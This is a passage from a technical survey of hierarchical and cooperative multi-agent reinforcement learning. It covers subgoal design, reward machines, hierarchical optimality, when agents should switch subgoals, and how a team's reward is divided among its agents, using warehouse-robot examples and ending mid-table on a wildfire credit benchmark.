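The controller alone kept more than 96% of the agents safe in every task, but many of them got stuck or took poor routes. In LidarBicycle it lowered the success rate. Waypoints made a large difference in LidarSpread, LidarLine and LinearDrone, and almost none in LidarTarget. The managers trained with only three agents, yet the system remained almost perfectly safe in tests with up to 21 agents or obstacles.

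A worker that doesn't learn also removes one source of instability, because the same waypoint in the same situation has the same range of outcomes throughout training. Guo and colleagues prove that the environment is therefore stationary for the managers as a group. It still changes for each individual manager as the others learn.

People supply the equations of motion, the safety distances and the simple controller that steers towards a waypoint. The safety proof assumes continuous time, but the simulation moves in steps and each agent tracks only its nearest neighbours, so safety violations still occurred at a rate below 2%. The method suits movement better than handling objects. In the warehouse, it could get robot 4 to shelf 12 without a crash, but it would work poorly for lifting the crate.

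### Skills that start as labels

In *Hierarchical Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Skill Discovery*, Yang, Borovikov and Zha (2019) tried to do without a designer's menu or any other description of the skills. The managers choose among labels that mean nothing at first. The worker is rewarded only for making its label *decodable*, meaning that someone who saw only the worker's trajectory could tell which label it had received.

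Suppose there are eight labels and a decoder network that predicts the label from the trajectory. At first the decoder is right about one time in eight. The worker is rewarded when the decoder is right, so it learns to move differently for each label, and the decoder learns to recognise the differences. After enough training, the labels stand for eight distinct behaviours. The managers learn from the team's reward which labels work well together. Training is centralised, but afterwards each agent chooses its own labels and actions from its own observations. Yang and colleagues report that useful skills and cooperative play emerged in a simulated team game.

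The main advantage is that nobody has to write a reward for each skill, but distinct behaviours need not be useful. For example, driving in clockwise circles is easy to tell apart from driving in anticlockwise circles, but neither delivers a package. The task reward affects the skills only indirectly, through the managers' choice of which ones to use. Later work tried to define skills in terms of the whole team. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) describes MASD, a method that looks for skills that carry as much information as possible about the states and skills of all the agents together.

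### Reward machines

When the order of events matters, a designer can specify it with a *reward machine*, a diagram of states and transitions that tracks progress and gives out reward. Zheng and Yu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines*, define a reward machine by a finite set of states U, a starting state u₀, a set of terminal states F, a transition function δ(u, l) and a reward function R(u, l). Here l is the set of events that have just happened, such as "robot 4 is at the scale". A separate labelling function determines these events from what the agents did.

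Suppose every crate has to cross a weighing scale before it goes to the dispatch bay, and the robot's sensors can't show whether a crate has crossed it. A machine with three states is enough to track this. It starts in *unweighed*. When the robot takes the crate over the scale, the machine moves to *weighed* and gives a reward of 0. When the robot then reaches the dispatch bay, the machine moves to *delivered*, gives a reward of 1 and stops. If the robot reaches the bay while the machine is still in *unweighed*, the state doesn't change and the reward is 0.

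Without the machine, the same action at the same bay would earn 1 on some days and 0 on others, for no reason the robot could observe. If the robot also receives the machine's state as an input, it can learn to drive to the scale in one state and to the bay in the other, so each transition works like a subgoal. An algorithm called Q-learning for reward machines uses every move to update the estimates for every state of the machine, because the diagram gives the reward the move would have earned in each. For example, a robot that takes an unweighed crate to the bay earns nothing, but it still learns how to get a weighed one there.

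For a team, the diagram can become very large. In one of Zheng and Yu's tests, three agents must get through a door that opens only while agents hold down certain pairs of four buttons. In one solution, agents 1 and 2 hold buttons a and b while agent 3 goes through. Agent 3 then holds button c on the far side while agent 1 stays on a, and agent 2 goes through. Finally, agent 2 holds d and agent 3 stays on c while agent 1 goes through. A single machine for this task has 32 states and 24 routes from start to finish.

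Zheng and Yu replace the single machine with three levels of smaller ones. At the bottom, each event that involves one agent, such as pressing button a or reaching the other room, has a two-state machine. The middle level has four plans, written with placeholders instead of particular agents. The top level is complete when any plan is complete. The single machine has 24 routes because it repeats each of the four plans for each of the six ways to assign three agents to its parts. The hierarchy saves space by writing each plan only once. When a high-level policy assigns subtasks, it must give one to every agent in its group and may consider only combinations that would advance its machine.

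The hierarchical method learned to get all three agents through the door. Three comparison methods, given the same basic events to learn from, found no workable policy, even though two of them used the 32-state machine, which also contained the solutions. But the designers had largely solved the puzzle before training began by supplying the four plans. The agents still had to learn who should do what and how to reach the buttons. Zheng and Yu acknowledge that the method needs a lot of human knowledge, and only the two-state machines at the bottom of the hierarchy are automatic.

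A designer can also start from a logical description. Zheng and Yu cite a proof by Camacho and colleagues that certain formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for stating what must happen and in what order, can be turned into reward machines. Later research on teams that learn from formal specifications includes *SpecMAGIC* (2026), which aims to generalise across many tasks.

### What makes a subgoal useful

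The different ways these methods fail suggest four requirements for a subgoal. It should be *reachable*, so that the worker has a realistic chance of achieving it before the next one arrives. It should be *stable* while the worker learns. If an order to go to shelf 12 leads to aimless wandering in the first week and a quick trip in the third, the manager's early experience of that order is misleading. It should be *informative* about the task, which rules out subgoals such as driving in circles. In a team, it should also be *compatible* with the other agents' subgoals, so two agents should not be ordered to pick up the same piece of trash.

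Recent work on single agents has found ways to enforce the first three.

#### Reachability

*Hierarchical Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (Haramati, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the worker's own value function to test reachability. The worker, a simulated robot arm, receives −1 at every step until it reaches its goal. The value V(s, g) of state s for goal g is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left, apart from discounting. This estimate becomes unreliable for distant goals. Neighbouring states differ by only about one step, so if the error is larger than that, the worker can't reliably choose which way to move.

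The remedy is to give the arm nearer goals. A diffusion model, the kind of generator that many image programs use, learns from recorded data to propose states a limited number of steps ahead. The method discards every proposal whose value from the current state falls below a threshold, then picks the remaining one nearest the final goal. For example, suppose each step counts as −1 and the threshold is −30. Proposal A is 12 steps away and 70 from the goal, B is 25 steps away and 50 from the goal, and C is 60 steps away and 20 from the goal. C is nearest the goal but falls below the threshold, so the arm heads for B. If the best remaining proposal is no closer to the goal than the arm's current state, the arm heads directly for the goal.

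In the hardest task, the arm must move three cubes to target positions using only camera images. It succeeded 64.3% of the time with this method and 25.0% without subgoals. Without the threshold, success fell to 46.3%, below the 57.3% that Haramati and colleagues got by choosing proposals at random. An ambitious subgoal that the worker can't reach may therefore be worse than a mediocre one that it can. On two other image-based tasks, removing the threshold changed the result by less than two percentage points, probably because most proposals were already within range.

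#### Stability

The arm had finished learning before it received any subgoals, so its range was fixed. In *S3*, Srivastava and Jerath (2026) consider a worker that is still learning, and argue that the manager should prefer subgoals whose outcomes it can predict. A robot might be able to get through a narrow doorway or reach a nearby junction, but if it often gets stuck in the doorway, the junction is the safer subgoal.

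While the manager and worker train, a third network learns to predict where the worker will be c steps after it receives a subgoal. It predicts a spread of possible landing points, and it can represent several separate outcomes. The manager's reward includes a term that discourages spread, which S3 measures by adding up the variances of the landing point in every dimension:

$$\Phi = -\beta\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\mathrm{Cov}(s_{t+c}\mid s_t, g_t)\right)$$

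If the worker ends up 2 metres beyond a doorway half the time and 2 metres short of it the other half, the variance in that direction is 4. If it always lands within a few centimetres of the junction, the variance is close to 0. Because the prediction network keeps training, a doorway no longer carries a large penalty once the worker has mastered it.

Srivastava and Jerath tested S3 with a simulated four-legged robot and compared it with two earlier hierarchical methods. HIRO relabels a failed attempt as if the worker's final position had been the manager's subgoal. HRAC, on which S3 builds, restricts the manager to subgoals the worker can reach in a few steps. In Ant Fall, the robot must push a block into a gap and then cross it, and one mistake can ruin the attempt. S3 succeeded in 37.4% of episodes, HIRO in 5.9% and HRAC in none, so limiting the manager to nearby subgoals was not enough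 for this task. In Ant Maze, where the robot only has to navigate, S3 scored 82.7% and HRAC 83.2%.

The results on a third task, Ant Push, are hard to interpret. S3 averaged 18.6% success and HRAC 18.0%, but HRAC's standard error was also 18.0 points. The same mean and standard error would result if one of five training runs succeeded 90% of the time and the other four never did.

Srivastava and Jerath plotted where the agent ended up during training on Ant Push. These points moved towards the subgoals and away from the side where a push permanently blocks the route. This eases the concern that subgoals might tell the agent to stand still because that is the most predictable instruction, but the evidence comes from a single task.

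#### Relevance to the task

A subgoal can be easy to reach and completely predictable without helping with the task. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) searches by experiment for the subgoals that do help. In its example, a craftsman needs wood and stone to make a pickaxe and is rewarded only for the pickaxe. The agent starts with a list of things it could obtain but doesn't know which depend on which.

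The agent first learns to get items that need no ingredients, here wood and stone. It then adds one of these to a set of items to experiment with, obtains the items in that set over many episodes, and records what else becomes possible. With stone alone, it will probably find nothing. After it adds wood, it can discover that the two together lead to a pickaxe, which it trains on next. One version of the method decides what to add first by estimating each subgoal's *causal effect* on the final goal. This is the chance of reaching the final goal when the agent makes sure it has the item, minus the chance when it makes sure it doesn't.

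Choosing subgoals this way can save a lot of training. If the n subgoals form a tree in which each leads to b others, the training needed for the targeted search grows no faster than b·log²(n), while the training needed when choosing at random grows at least as fast as b·n². The proof assumes that the agent identifies every dependency correctly. In a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the agent missed or falsely identified an average of 12.3 dependencies, compared with 19.8 for an earlier method. It identified fewer false dependencies (6.3 against 15.6) but missed slightly more true ones (6.0 against 4.2). Despite these errors, it learned to reach the final goal faster than the earlier methods did.

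A person still has to name the items that might matter. Khorasani and colleagues also assume that once the agent has achieved a subgoal, it stays achieved. This assumption is reasonable for a skill or a tool, but it often fails in a warehouse, where another robot may take the crate or block an aisle that was clear.

#### The missing tests on teams

None of these three methods has been tested on a team. The experiments used one robot arm, one four-legged robot and one craftsman. Each measure would need to change for a team, because where the other robots are going affects whether robot 4 can reach shelf 12, and how predictably. For example, two robots may each be able to reach a different shelf alone but not at the same time, if the only way to both shelves is a single narrow aisle.

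Some work does use value functions to pick subgoals for teams. *MASTARS* (2026) creates extra training data from recordings of several agents. Each agent's subgoal is the moment in its recorded trajectory with the highest estimated value. The method keeps the recording up to that moment and generates a new continuation, one agent at a time so that the continuations fit together. But each agent has already reached its subgoal in the recording, so the method doesn't need to determine, as a warehouse manager would, whether a worker could reach a new target while its teammates pursue theirs.

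### Teammates with different goals

So far, the agents have all worked towards one task. If they want different things, a manager also has to decide whether a subgoal is worth pursuing with the partner it happens to have. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, study this with one learning agent and one teammate that it has not trained with. The goals worth pursuing are

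$$\mathcal{G}^{*} = \mathcal{G}^{\text{own}} \cap \left(\mathcal{G}^{\text{teammate}} \cup \mathcal{G}^{\text{solo}}\right)$$

A goal must reward the agent, and either the teammate must share the goal or the agent must be able to achieve it alone.

In a fruit-picking example, an agent earns reward for apples and plums, its teammate earns reward for plums and oranges, and large fruit takes two agents to pick. The agent gets no reward for picking oranges. If it waits beside a large apple, it is too cooperative, because its teammate has no reason to help. If it picks small apples while a large plum is available, it isn't cooperative enough, because goals that need two agents always give more reward in this setting.

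Their method, GRILL, gets its subgoals from recordings of scripted agents. It splits the recordings into short stretches, in each of which an agent pursues one goal. One network labels each stretch, and two others use the label to predict the actions taken and the final observation. None of the networks is given the goals. The network that predicts actions then becomes the worker, so the worker learns by imitation and needs no subgoal reward. The manager uses reinforcement learning to learn which label to choose. This division makes sense because every agent picks an apple the same way, but whether to pick it depends on who else is there.

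In a foraging game with three kinds of fruit, GRILL chose worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time, whether the two agents' goals overlapped fully, partly or not at all. It got more reward than the three comparison methods in every case. But when cooperation was possible, it cooperated too little, and slightly less than the comparison methods did. The 90% figure doesn't reflect this, because a small fruit that the agent can pick alone counts as worthwhile even when a better joint goal is available.

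The agent also received a noisy signal about its teammate's goal. Taylor-Davies and colleagues tested a version of GRILL that also learns to predict the teammate's actions. This prediction raised returns by 5.5% when the signal was fairly clear, 95.2% when it was very noisy, and 142.6% when there was no signal. Observing a partner's actions can therefore make up for not knowing its goal, at least for two agents that can both see the whole grid.

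### Which subgoals a person can read

If a robot does something strange, its operator will want to know what it was trying to do. The method that produced the subgoal affects how easy that is to find out.

| Source | What the worker receives | What a person supplies | How a person can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task tree | A named subtask | The menu and a completion rule for each entry | Directly |
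| Reward machine | An event to bring about | The events and their possible orders | Directly, along with what comes next |
| Waypoint | A position | Equations of motion, safety distances, a simple controller | As a point on a map, without the reason for it |
| Skill discovery | A label | The number of labels | By watching what the worker does |
| Imitation, as in GRILL | A label | Recordings of competent agents | By watching what the worker does |

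Much of this pattern arises because people can easily understand subgoals that other people wrote. Waypoints are the exception, since an algorithm chooses them, but an operator can still understand them because they are positions on a floor. The feudal network that played video games also chose its own subgoals, but they were directions in a space the network had learned, and people could interpret them only by studying the corresponding game screens.

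Haramati and colleagues' subgoals fall in between. Their manager works with learned numbers, but a decoder can turn these back into a picture of the scene the arm should create. Most of the pictures make sense, and typically only one or two of the three cubes have moved. Occasionally the same cube appears twice, once where it is and once where it should end up, so an operator can see that the subgoal itself is faulty.

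Language models can now write the list of subgoals. *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026) uses one to propose sequences such as "pick up the key", "open the door" and "reach the goal", trains an agent on each sequence and keeps the sequence with the highest average return. During the task, a second model compares the camera image with the text to determine which subgoal is active, and the worker's reward depends on the result. An operator can therefore read the subgoal "pick up the key" without knowing which images the second model will match to it.

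## When every subgoal is reached and the task still suffers

An operator may be able to read every subgoal, see that the robots reach all of them, and still find that packages leave late. This can happen even if the task reward is right and no robot has found a loophole.

### Three standards for a policy

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) distinguishes three standards for a policy. An *optimal* policy earns the highest expected return of any policy. A *hierarchically optimal* policy earns the highest expected return among the policies that the given hierarchy allows. A *recursively optimal* policy only has to be best for each subtask in isolation, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

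Suppose a robot has to leave a room and reach a goal outside. Door 1 is 3 steps away, and the goal is another 10 steps from there. Door 2 is 5 steps away, and the goal is another 4 steps from there. The manager's first subgoal is "leave the room", and the worker loses 1 point per step until the robot is outside. The worker chooses door 1 because it loses 3 points instead of 5, so the robot reaches the goal in 13 steps instead of the 9 it would have needed through door 2.

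The 13-step route is recursively optimal, since the robot could not have left the room any faster or taken a shorter path afterwards. But it isn't hierarchically optimal, because "leave the room, then go to the goal" also allows the robot to use door 2, which makes the whole route shorter.

The best route does not always fit the hierarchy as it does in this example. In Dietterich's "fickle taxi" test, a passenger changes destination with probability 0.3 just after the ride begins. A taxi that has to finish driving to the old destination responds too late, so even the best hierarchical policy falls short of the optimal one. Dietterich's method, MAXQ, reached the hierarchically optimal level after about 40,000 steps. Q-learning without a hierarchy took about twice as long to reach that level, but could then keep improving until it reached the optimum.

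### What a subtask's value leaves out

MAXQ computes the value of a choice inside a subtask as a sum:

$$Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)$$

Here i is the subtask, s is the state, and a is either a single action or a smaller subtask. V is the expected reward while a runs. C, the *completion function*, is the expected reward from the end of a until the end of i.

In one of Dietterich's examples, a taxi is one square from its passenger. It loses 1 point for driving there and another for picking the passenger up, so the subtask "get" has a value of −2. It then loses 8 points during the delivery and gains 20 for completing it, so the completion value is 12 and the total is 10. This total is correct, but the policy inside "get" learns only from the −2. That does no harm here, because "get" always ends with the passenger on board at the pick-up point. The subtask "leave the room", however, can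 end at either of two doors, and its policy does not learn from the later rewards that depend on which door was used. According to Dietterich, earlier researchers had not noticed the problem because each of their subtasks had only one end state.

The remedy is to account for what happens after the subtask ends. In MAXQ, the designer can do this by attaching a *pseudo-reward* to each state in which a subtask can end. With pseudo-rewards of −10 for door 1 and −4 for door 2, the totals are −13 and −9, so the worker takes door 2.

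Mistakes in defining when a subtask ends can do much more damage. In an example from Dietterich, a robot moves between two neighbouring rooms, with the goal in the right-hand one. The left-hand subtask is to leave the room, and the right-hand subtask is to reach the goal or leave the room. From most squares in the right-hand room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot walks back out. It then goes back and forth forever, completing one subtask after another. Counting the right-hand subtask as achieved only when the robot reaches the goal solves the problem.

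Good pseudo-rewards are hard to choose because they depend on the rest of the task. If the goal moves, the values of −10 and −4 are wrong. With pseudo-rewards of zero at both doors, the robot can learn once how to leave the room and reuse that policy for every destination, although it won't always take the best door. It can also ignore the destination while learning. Without this kind of simplification, MAXQ took longer to converge on the fickle taxi task than Q-learning without a hierarchy.

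*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that a designer can compromise by giving a subtask only the extra information that matters. "Leave the room" could become "leave the room for the loading bay", though each destination would add to what the agent has to learn.

*A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012) uses a sum with a third term for all the reward that comes after the subtask ends. This term can depend on almost every detail of the world, so learning it directly may take an enormous amount of data. The method instead calculates it from the parent task's estimates of how good each end state is, and the subtask learns only how its choices affect where it ends. In a small taxi world with two passengers, a recursively optimal learner did slightly worse than this method because it took generous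 passengers to remote places too often. It counted the payment, which came within the subtask, but not the later disadvantage of being far from the next passenger.

The third term doesn't affect a choice if every option leads to the same end state. This seems true of a lone robot on its way to shelf 12 as long as its battery charge doesn't matter. If charge does matter, the end states differ because different routes leave the robot with different amounts of it. In a team, the end state also includes where the other robots are when it arrives.

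### Two robots, two doors

Suppose two robots start together and head for the same goal. If both use the same door, the second has to wait 6 steps. The team finishes when both have arrived.

| Doors | First robot arrives | Second robot arrives | Team finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take door 1 | 13 | 19 | 19 |
| Both take door 2 | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| One takes each door | 9 | 13 | 13 |

Robots trained only to leave fast both take door 1 and finish at step 19. With pseudo-rewards of −10 and −4, they both take door 2 and finish at step 15. Correcting the subgoal's reward saves 4 steps, but the team is still 2 steps slower than it could be because each robot chooses as if it were alone. No other fixed pair of pseudo-rewards would solve this for two identical robots, since both would choose the door with the better total.

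A manager that chooses for both robots at once can compare all the combinations and send one robot to each door. Two robots and two doors give only four combinations, but the number grows exponentially with team size, as it did for the manager of the simulated Dematic warehouse.

*Multi-agent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Termination* (Han, Böhmer and colleagues, 2019) avoids the joint choice by having every agent announce its current subgoal and consider the others' latest announcements when it chooses. If robot A has announced door 2, robot B can compare 15 steps with 13 and take door 1. This doesn't work if both choose at the same moment, because neither has the other's new choice yet.

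### Holding a subgoal until it ends

An announcement is useful only if the robot keeps to it. In hierarchical methods, a worker often holds its subgoal until it reaches it or runs out of time, and holding subgoals for several steps was important to the success of Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchies. But holding a subgoal can also make a robot finish something that is no longer worth doing. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) analyses this loss for a single agent.

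They compare two ways of running the same hierarchy. In *semi-Markov execution*, the manager keeps each subgoal until it ends. In *Markov execution*, the manager chooses a subgoal again at every step. Both use the same subgoals and subgoal rewards.

In their example, a robot has to get around a large obstacle, and its manager can choose only subgoals exactly 5 steps away. One square on the left-hand route throws the robot two squares forward half the time, just past its first subgoal. If the robot must keep that subgoal until it gets there, it has to step back after a jump, so the trip takes 12 steps with or without the jump. If the manager can choose a new subgoal after a jump, the robot carries on and saves 2 steps each time it jumps, for an average of 11.

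The right-hand route has a square that sends the robot to the far end of the corridor half the time. A manager trained to choose a subgoal at every step moves the robot on and off that square until it jumps, and the trip averages 8 steps. If the same manager has to keep each subgoal until the robot reaches it, the robot walks back down the corridor after a jump to reach the subgoal it skipped, and the trip takes 14 steps.

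| Average steps to the goal | Holds each subgoal to its end | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Manager trained to hold subgoals | 12 | 11 |
| Manager trained to choose at every step | 14 | 8 |

Liu and Jing call the difference between 12 and 11 *execution suboptimality*, because it comes from how the robot uses a policy it has already learned. They call the difference between 11 and 8 *policy suboptimality*, because the manager learned the best policy for the wrong way of running the hierarchy.

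They prove that in a two-level hierarchy, neither difference can be negative. If a manager is optimal for holding subgoals, letting it choose at every step never lowers its expected return, and the optimal manager for choosing at every step does at least as well as that. The proof assumes that the workers' policies are fixed, the next state depends only on the current state and action, rewards are bounded, and the task has at least some minimum chance of ending at each step. In deeper hierarchies, the guarantee that choosing again does no harm also requires every subtask available to a lower-level task to be available to the task above it. Liu and Jing give a counterexample where this condition fails and choosing again makes performance worse. These guarantees don't extend to a manager that is only partly trained.

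In experiments, the loss depended heavily on chance events. In a four-room maze where a third of moves went to a randomly chosen neighbouring square, an agent with eight options needed an average of 28.9 steps when it held each option to its end. Choosing an option afresh at every step reduced this to 23.4, and training the agent to run this way reduced it to 16.8. With the same training, a simulated four-legged robot on a randomised navigation task succeeded 49.1% of the time when it held its subgoals and 72.1% when it didn't. On the ordinary version, its success rate rose only from 91.7% to 94.0%.

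However, choosing at every step from the start of training worked badly. It interrupts workers before they finish a subtask, so they learn less about how to finish it. Liu and Jing therefore recommend holding subgoals while the agent collects experience and choosing at every step once training is over. Dietterich had used a gradual version of this in the fickle taxi test. At first the taxi could continue for 500 steps without reconsidering, and the limit fell by 10 after each trial until it reconsidered at every step. It then reached optimal performance, which a strictly hierarchical policy could not. Choosing at every step requires the manager to compare its options each time and to have good value estimates for every state, not only those where subtasks begin or end.

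### Agents that finish at different times

An agent in a team may need to change its plan because of a chance event or a teammate's decision. Han and colleagues describe a taxi on its way to a passenger when another taxi becomes free and heads for the same one. The first taxi will arrive too late, but it drives there anyway if it has to keep its subgoal.

It also isn't obvious when a manager should choose subgoals for the whole team, because the workers rarely finish together. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with Concurrent Temporally Extended Actions*, Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan (2013) consider two rules for subtasks that run in parallel. The next decision can come when any subtask ends, which interrupts the rest, or when all have ended. If one robot needs 3 steps to reach its door and another needs 5, the "any" rule interrupts the second robot 2 steps from its door, and the "all" rule leaves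 the first robot idle for 2 steps.

Both problems get worse as the team grows. If 24 workers have subgoals that last about 30 steps and end at unrelated times, at least one subgoal ends on more than half of all steps. The "any" rule would interrupt the workers that often, and the "all" rule would keep them waiting for the slowest. Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan prove that standard methods for semi-Markov decision processes work with either rule, but they assume that parallel subtasks affect separate parts of the state. That is true when someone walks to a car while reaching for the keys, but not when two robots are at the same door.

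Han and colleagues let each agent decide for itself when to drop a subgoal, and charge it for doing so. The value of stopping is

$$Q(\text{stop}) = \max_{o} Q(o) - \delta$$

where o is any subgoal the agent could choose and δ is the charge. With δ = 0.1, an agent whose current subgoal is worth 0.80 would not switch to one worth 0.85, but would switch to one worth 0.95.

They compared this rule with holding subgoals to the end and with switching whenever another subgoal looked better. In the taxi test, ten taxis collected 20 passengers. In the pursuit test, ten agents chased ten prey, and each capture needed at least two agents.

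| Rule | Chance of switching per step (taxis) | Switched at once when a new passenger appeared | Reward, taxis | Reward, pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold to the end | 10.9% | 3% | 0.52 | −1.42 |
| Switch whenever another looks better | 59.9% | 77% | 12.39 | 4.65 |
| Switch at a charge | 24.1% | 63% | 15.29 | 12.50 |

Holding each subgoal to the end did poorly partly because agents reacted slowly, but also because the subgoals were landmarks three squares apart, so a taxi often had to switch partway to reach a passenger who was not standing on one. The advantage of the charge over free switching is easier to explain. When agents switch on more than half of all steps, their announcements soon go out of date, which matters most when they have to surround the same prey. With the charge but without announcements, the pursuit agents scored −0.84.

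Liu and Jing's proof shows that switching without a penalty does no harm for a single agent with an optimal manager. It did harm in these team tests because the agents relied on one another's commitments. Penalizing switching therefore raised the task reward the team earned, even though the penalty is not part of that reward. Someone has to set the size of the penalty, and the best value may differ between tasks.

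### Poor results without a gamed reward

The two robots in the example took 19 steps to do a 13-step job, but this wasn't specification gaming, because they left the room as fast as they could, which is what the designer meant by the subgoal. A robot would be gaming the specification if, for example, it registered as "outside" by pushing an arm through the doorway.

To find the cause, an engineer can keep the same subgoals and change one part of the system at a time. Adding the value of what follows each door to the subgoal's reward tests whether that reward is the problem. Assigning the doors jointly tests whether the robots are getting in each other's way, and letting the manager choose at every step tests whether holding subgoals for longer hurts performance. Some shortfall may also be deliberate. As Klissarov and colleagues note, hierarchical agents typically give up some performance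 in exchange for learning from less data. Poor results alone therefore don't show that a robot has gamed its reward, so the engineer also has to check how it met its subgoals.

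## Dividing and shaping a team's reward

Robots that all reach their subgoals may still get in one another's way. Whether they learn to avoid this depends on how the designer turns the team's score into a reward for each robot. The designer has to divide the score among the robots, and may also add rewards for progress made before the score arrives.

### Three ways to divide a score

A *shared reward*, also called a team or global reward, gives every agent the whole team's score. An *individual* or local reward pays each agent for something measured about that agent alone, such as the 0.1 that pickers in Dematic's simulator earned for each item they loaded. A *difference reward* pays agent i the team's score minus the score the team would have had if agent i had done something else:

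$$D_i = G(a) - G(a_{-i}, c_i)$$

Here G is the team's score, a is the set of all the agents' actions, a₋ᵢ is that set without agent i's action, and cᵢ is a *default action*, such as standing still.

Suppose robots A and B lift a crate too heavy for either alone, and the team scores 10. Later, A and B both scan the same shelf, a job one robot could have done, and the team again scores 10. Robot C is idle both times. The individual reward in this table gives 10 to each robot that took part in a finished job.

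| Rewards for A, B and C | Shared | Individual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B lift a crate that needs two robots | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 0 | 10, 10, 0 |
| A and B scan a shelf that needs one robot | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Without A, the crate would have stayed on the floor, so A's difference reward for the lift is 10 − 0 = 10. B would still have scanned the shelf without A, so A's difference reward for the scan is 10 − 10 = 0. The individual reward is as high for the duplicated scan as for the lift, even though A's scan adds nothing. The difference rewards add up to 20 for the lift and 0 for the scan, which is harmless because they are training signals, not shares of the team's score.

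Because the subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent i did at that step, any action that raises the agent's difference reward also raises the team's reward, as Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*. But a difference reward can be unhelpful while a team is still learning to cooperate. If A arrives at the heavy crate alone, it gets 0, the same as for staying away, so it has no reason to be there when B comes. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, describes an earlier remedy called D++, which adds imagined copies of the agent. A and one copy of itself would lift the crate, and the score would rise by 10.

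Under a shared reward, C gets 10 for doing nothing. This can lead to the *lazy-agent problem*, which *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) reports in teams that learn from one joint reward. The reward for doing nothing doesn't make C lazy by itself, since C would get even more if it helped to move another crate. But when C tries to help, its clumsy first attempts get in the way of A and B and lower everyone's reward, so C learns to keep still. Similarly, in a football team that earns reward for goals, the weaker player's shots usually turn out worse, so that player learns not to shoot. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) also found lazy agents in teams of language models.

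Individual rewards give C a reason to work, but they can set agents against one another. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 100 agents that choose among five sections of a beach. A section with x people on it is worth x·e^(−x/7), which is highest at seven people. The third person on a section gets an individual reward of 1.95 and the fourteenth gets 1.89, even though the third improves the section and the fourteenth makes it worse. Their difference rewards, +0.45 and −0.13, reflect these effects. In the experiment, agents did worst with individual rewards, better with the shared reward, and better still with difference rewards.

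The ranking changed in a second test, where four agents spread out over a grid to observe points of interest. Individual rewards did as well as difference rewards on a small grid and better on a large one. Devlin and colleagues explain the small-grid result by saying that these agents are less likely to interfere with one another than people crowding onto a beach, and that each can quickly tell which of its actions worked. Individual rewards are therefore a reasonable choice when agents seldom interfere with one another. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) also favours individual rewards for very large teams, where a shared reward carries little information about any one agent.

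### Estimating credit without a simulator

Computing an agent's difference reward requires the score the team would have received if that agent had taken a default action instead. A designer with a simulator can get this score by rerunning the step once for each agent, but still has to choose the default action. Standing still is a natural choice for a warehouse robot but not for an aircraft.

COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), the method of Foerster and colleagues, avoids both requirements. It trains a central critic to predict the team's return for every action an agent could take while its teammates' actions stay the same. The agent then learns from

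$$A_i = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i)\, Q\left(s, (a_{-i}, a'_i)\right)$$

The sum is the critic's average prediction over all of the agent's actions, weighted by how likely its policy is to choose each one, and it replaces the default action. Suppose robot A lifts with probability 0.5, waits with probability 0.3 and drives off with probability 0.2, and the critic predicts team returns of 10, 4 and 2. The average is 6.6, so lifting gets a credit of 10 − 6.6 = 3.4 and waiting gets 4 − 6.6 = −2.6. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) instead draws the default at random from the agent's own past actions.

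VDN (value-decomposition networks), the method of Sunehag and colleagues, divides up the team's value instead of its reward. Each agent has a value estimate based on its own observations, and training adjusts all the estimates until their sum predicts the team's return:

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i Q_i$$

VDN adds the agents' values together to get the team's value, so the team maximises the sum when each agent picks the action with its own highest value. The agents therefore don't need a central controller after training. In one test, two agents fetched items, and the team earned 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each drop-off. Each agent's value estimate came to rise mainly before its own pick-ups and drop-offs, although the reward did not identify which agent had earned it. On a map with a single corridor, one agent still became lazy under VDN when the two had separate networks, but not when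 they shared one.

A sum also can't represent the heavy crate, because A's lifting is worth 10 if B lifts too and nothing otherwise. *QMIX* (2018) replaces the sum with a small neural network that combines the agents' values, subject to one condition:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

The team's value never falls when one agent's value rises, because none of the network's weights can be negative. If each robot's value is 1 for lifting and 0 for staying away, the combination 10·max(0, Q_A + Q_B − 1) correctly gives 10 when both lift and 0 otherwise.

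However, under this condition, QMIX can't represent the correct team values in the two-door example, where each robot should take the door that the other doesn't. When both choose at once, A would have to value the first door more than the second and also the second more than the first. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) drops the condition, on the hypothesis that agents will still learn to make consistent choices if they mostly choose the actions they currently rate highest.

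### Whether learned credit is right

A critic may predict the team's return well and still misjudge how much each agent contributed. Moghaddasi built a wildfire simulator to test this. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a randomly spreading fire, and the simulator can restart from any moment with different actions but the same random events. Moghaddasi used MAPPO to train teams on four kinds of feedback, with eight runs of each. The burn score measures how long the land burned, so lower is better.

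| What each agent learns from | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Shared reward | 26.6% |
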